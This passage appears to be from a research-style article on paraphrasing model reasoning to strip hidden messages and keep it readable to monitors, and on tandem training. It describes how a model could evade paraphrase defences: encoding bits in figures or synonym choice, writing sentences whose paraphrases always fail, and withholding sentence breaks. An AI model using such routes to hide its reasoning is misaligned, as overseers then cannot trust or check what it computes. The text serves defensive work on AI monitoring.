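A paraphraser can close the gap by making the text less useful to the receiver or more useful to the sentinel. This one translated the code words into "heads" and "tails", so the sentinel could understand them too. For a monitor, this is better than deleting the signal, because it reveals what the model was computing. In the published samples, the paraphraser trained without the gap reward copied the code words, which is a safe way to keep the receiver's answer unchanged.

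The reward protects the receiver less than it seems to. Let e_R and e_S be 1 if the receiver and the sentinel answer correctly from the paraphrase, and 0 if they don't. If the receiver was right with the original text, the reward (leaving out a constant and a penalty for bad formatting) is:

(e_S − e_R) − (1 − e_R) = e_S − 1

The receiver's new answer cancels out of the reward because the paraphraser loses a point for making the receiver wrong but gains it back for narrowing the gap, so only the sentinel's answer affects the reward. A gain of 0.51 on a question with two possible answers means the receiver was right nearly every time, so this case covers almost all the examples. The receiver stayed accurate because a text that lets the sentinel work out how the coin landed also lets the receiver do so. The same reward might not keep the receiver accurate on a task where the two readers needed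 different information.

The result also comes from a single simple code, with a known receiver and questions with known answers, so it doesn't show that the paraphraser could translate an unfamiliar code. Knowing what to look for helps in other settings too, as when Zhou and May told paraphrasers which kind of content to flatten.

### What an unchanged answer leaves unprotected

For each flip, the original coin-flip reasoning recorded whether the coin landed on the same side as the last time or a different side, then gave the resulting state in code. In the published samples, the trained paraphraser kept the states but dropped the words "same side" and "different side". A reader can still see how the coin ended up, but can't check from the text why each state follows from the one before. The prompt included an instruction not to change the structure, but the reward didn't depend on following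 it.

The reward would also allow the paraphraser to correct the model's mistakes. If the model wrote a wrong intermediate state, a paraphrase with the right one could help the sentinel and get a higher reward. The monitor would then see sound reasoning that the model never produced. The reward also wouldn't protect doubts, abandoned plans or remarks about being tested, because none of them affects how the coin lands.

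*Semantic Chains* (2026) sets a stricter standard for rewording an argument. The new wording must keep the participants, roles and conditions in each step, along with the names that connect it to adjacent steps. For example, suppose there are two tanks. One step says that tank A gains 40 litres per minute, and the next says that tank A will be full by noon. Changing the first "tank A" to "the tank" can break the argument even though the final answer stays the same.

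This standard would keep the reasons for each coin state. But it protects only the steps that support the answer, and a monitor may be looking for other remarks. A developer could add questions about these to the training reward, such as whether the model expressed doubt, considered breaking a rule or mentioned being watched. Training would then reward the paraphraser for keeping such remarks, but only on topics someone had thought to ask about.

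### Fixed figures and length limits

Asking a paraphraser to keep the figures isn't enough, since it still lost some when the heavy prompt explicitly told it to keep them. A program can enforce the rule instead. *ReCast* (2026) describes a system that changes the names and topics in a chart and a question about it, but leaves the numbers unchanged at that stage. If a rewrite fails the number check, the system generates another. It then checks the meaning separately, which is useful because a sentence can have the right numbers and still be false.

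The check has to look for added numbers as well as missing ones. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) points out that a rewrite can keep every original number and still introduce new ones that cause errors in the calculation. Comparing the numbers in both directions would still miss the change that turned $18,742 in annual expenses into monthly expenses, or a sentence that swapped income and expenses. The program therefore needs to store each figure with its unit and what it measures, such as "applicant's expenses, 18,742, dollars per year". Extracting these labels from ordinary prose is a task for a language model, which can get them wrong.

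Strict matching also creates false alarms when a paraphraser writes 0.37 as 37%. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), a strict program marked 4,250 answers across the models tested as right when a quantity was in its usual form but wrong when the same quantity was in scientific notation. An audit found that most of those answers were recoverable, so strict matching had overstated the number of errors. Keeping the original notation is the easiest way to avoid these false alarms.

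Keeping figures unchanged weakens the defence, however, because a number can carry a hidden message. An arbitrary three-digit number can hold almost 10 bits, more than Roger and Greenblatt measured getting through a kilobyte of paraphrased text. A developer could keep only the numbers that appear in the question or follow from earlier steps, and flag the rest for inspection. This would work better for arithmetic than for estimates, where a model has to choose a figure that nobody can derive exactly.

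Length limits take little compute and catch refusals, missing sections and long additions. They would probably have caught the heavy paraphrase that broke off in its second section, but they are a poor guide to subtler drift. Anwar and colleagues' light and heavy prompts both lengthened summaries with the slant signal by an average of 14%, but the judge found damage in 6% of the light paraphrases and 14% of the heavy ones. Heavy paraphrases of the grammar summaries were 10% shorter than the originals, and 16% of them were damaged. A 25% limit, like the one in Anthropic's first test, would have allowed the average text in each group. Applying the limit to each passage would at least prevent an addition in one place from hiding an omission in another.

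### Entailment checks and multiple paraphrases

Two-way entailment checks could in principle catch changes to hedges, negations and conditions, which a number check ignores. The main difficulty is the checker's error rate. If it wrongly rejects 1% of faithful sentences, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one sentence in 63% of perfectly faithful 100-sentence texts. When a sentence fails the check, the paraphraser should therefore redo only that sentence.

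Retrying until a paraphrase passes the check can also weaken the defence. Entailment models have tended to approve sentences that share many words with the original, so retrying may end up selecting near-copies, which preserve signals hidden in the wording. Falling back on the original sentence after several failures is worse, because a model trained with this system could learn to write sentences whose paraphrases always fail, and those sentences would reach the next step unchanged. Deleting the sentence avoids this but loses its content. If the text goes only to a monitor, a visible marker in place of the sentence would at least show that something is missing.

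Comparing several paraphrases can help find sentences that are hard to interpret. If the model decides to delete a file in one version but only considers it in another, someone should look at the original. The comparison adds little for figures, which a program can check against the original. It also works only if the paraphrasers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three versions has a 10% chance of getting a claim wrong. At least two will be wrong 2.8% of the time if the errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always occur together. Versions from one model are likely to share errors, such as rounding up years of service.

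Combining the versions by majority vote repairs a hidden signal in the same way that it repairs a mistaken claim. For example, a paraphraser that swaps "big" and "large" one time in ten lets 0.53 bits through. A word-by-word vote over three independent paraphrases would restore the original word 97.2% of the time and let about 0.82 bits through. A safer system would use the vote only to decide which claims are correct, then release one acceptable version at random and keep the others private.

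### Making the original easier to follow

Roger and Greenblatt suggested penalising text that is hard to paraphrase, which encourages the model to write more clearly. But like training with a paraphraser, this could also discourage careful qualifications. For example, if a developer measured difficulty by how much paraphrasing changed the certainty of a claim, the model might learn to stop writing "probably".

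Tandem training pursues the same aim without a paraphraser. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) pairs the model being trained, the senior, with a fixed and usually weaker model, the junior. The two write a solution together, with a coin flip before each word deciding which of them continues. A correct final answer earns the senior a reward, so it does better if it writes reasoning that the junior can continue without ruining the solution. This means nobody has to define clear writing in advance. After training, the senior works alone.

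West and colleagues tested this on school maths problems with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The senior had learned a special notation for calculations and used it in 99% of its answers. Within 20 training updates with a junior that didn't use the notation, the senior's use of it fell to 0%. Its accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still above the junior's 24%. When they trained the senior alone with the same method, it still used the notation in 99% of its answers, and its accuracy fell by a similar amount. So training with the junior removed the notation, and the simple training method probably caused most of the loss in accuracy.

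Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the idea to longer reasoning on competition maths. Their senior began as a copy of the junior, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they compared it with a model trained in the ordinary way. Working alone, both models solved about the same share of problems within four attempts (54.9% and 55.6%). When the junior wrote every other step, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, while the other kept 94.3%. Tandem training took 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for ordinary training.

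Jiao and colleagues switched models between words during training because larger units are easy to exploit. If the junior model could take over only at the end of a sentence, the senior model could keep control by not ending its sentences. Similarly, if a paraphraser waits for a paragraph break, a model could avoid being paraphrased by not starting a new paragraph.

They also caution that a successful handover doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior's reasoning. The junior may have solved part of the problem independently, or the senior may have corrected its errors. Still, the need for readable reasoning is growing. Jiao and colleagues cite GPT-6 Astra, which plans its puzzle-game moves in its own algebraic shorthand. Tandem training would discourage the model from using such notation, which a weak paraphraser could easily mistranslate.

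Tandem training avoids paraphrasing errors because the monitor reads the senior's own words. It may offer less protection against a deliberately hidden code, because the junior only adds words between the ones that carry the signal, whereas a paraphraser replaces them. The senior could write reasoning that the junior can follow and still hide a message in its choice of synonyms. Neither study tested for such codes. The special notation that disappeared was openly visible and hindered the junior, but training might not penalize a code that didn't affect the junior.
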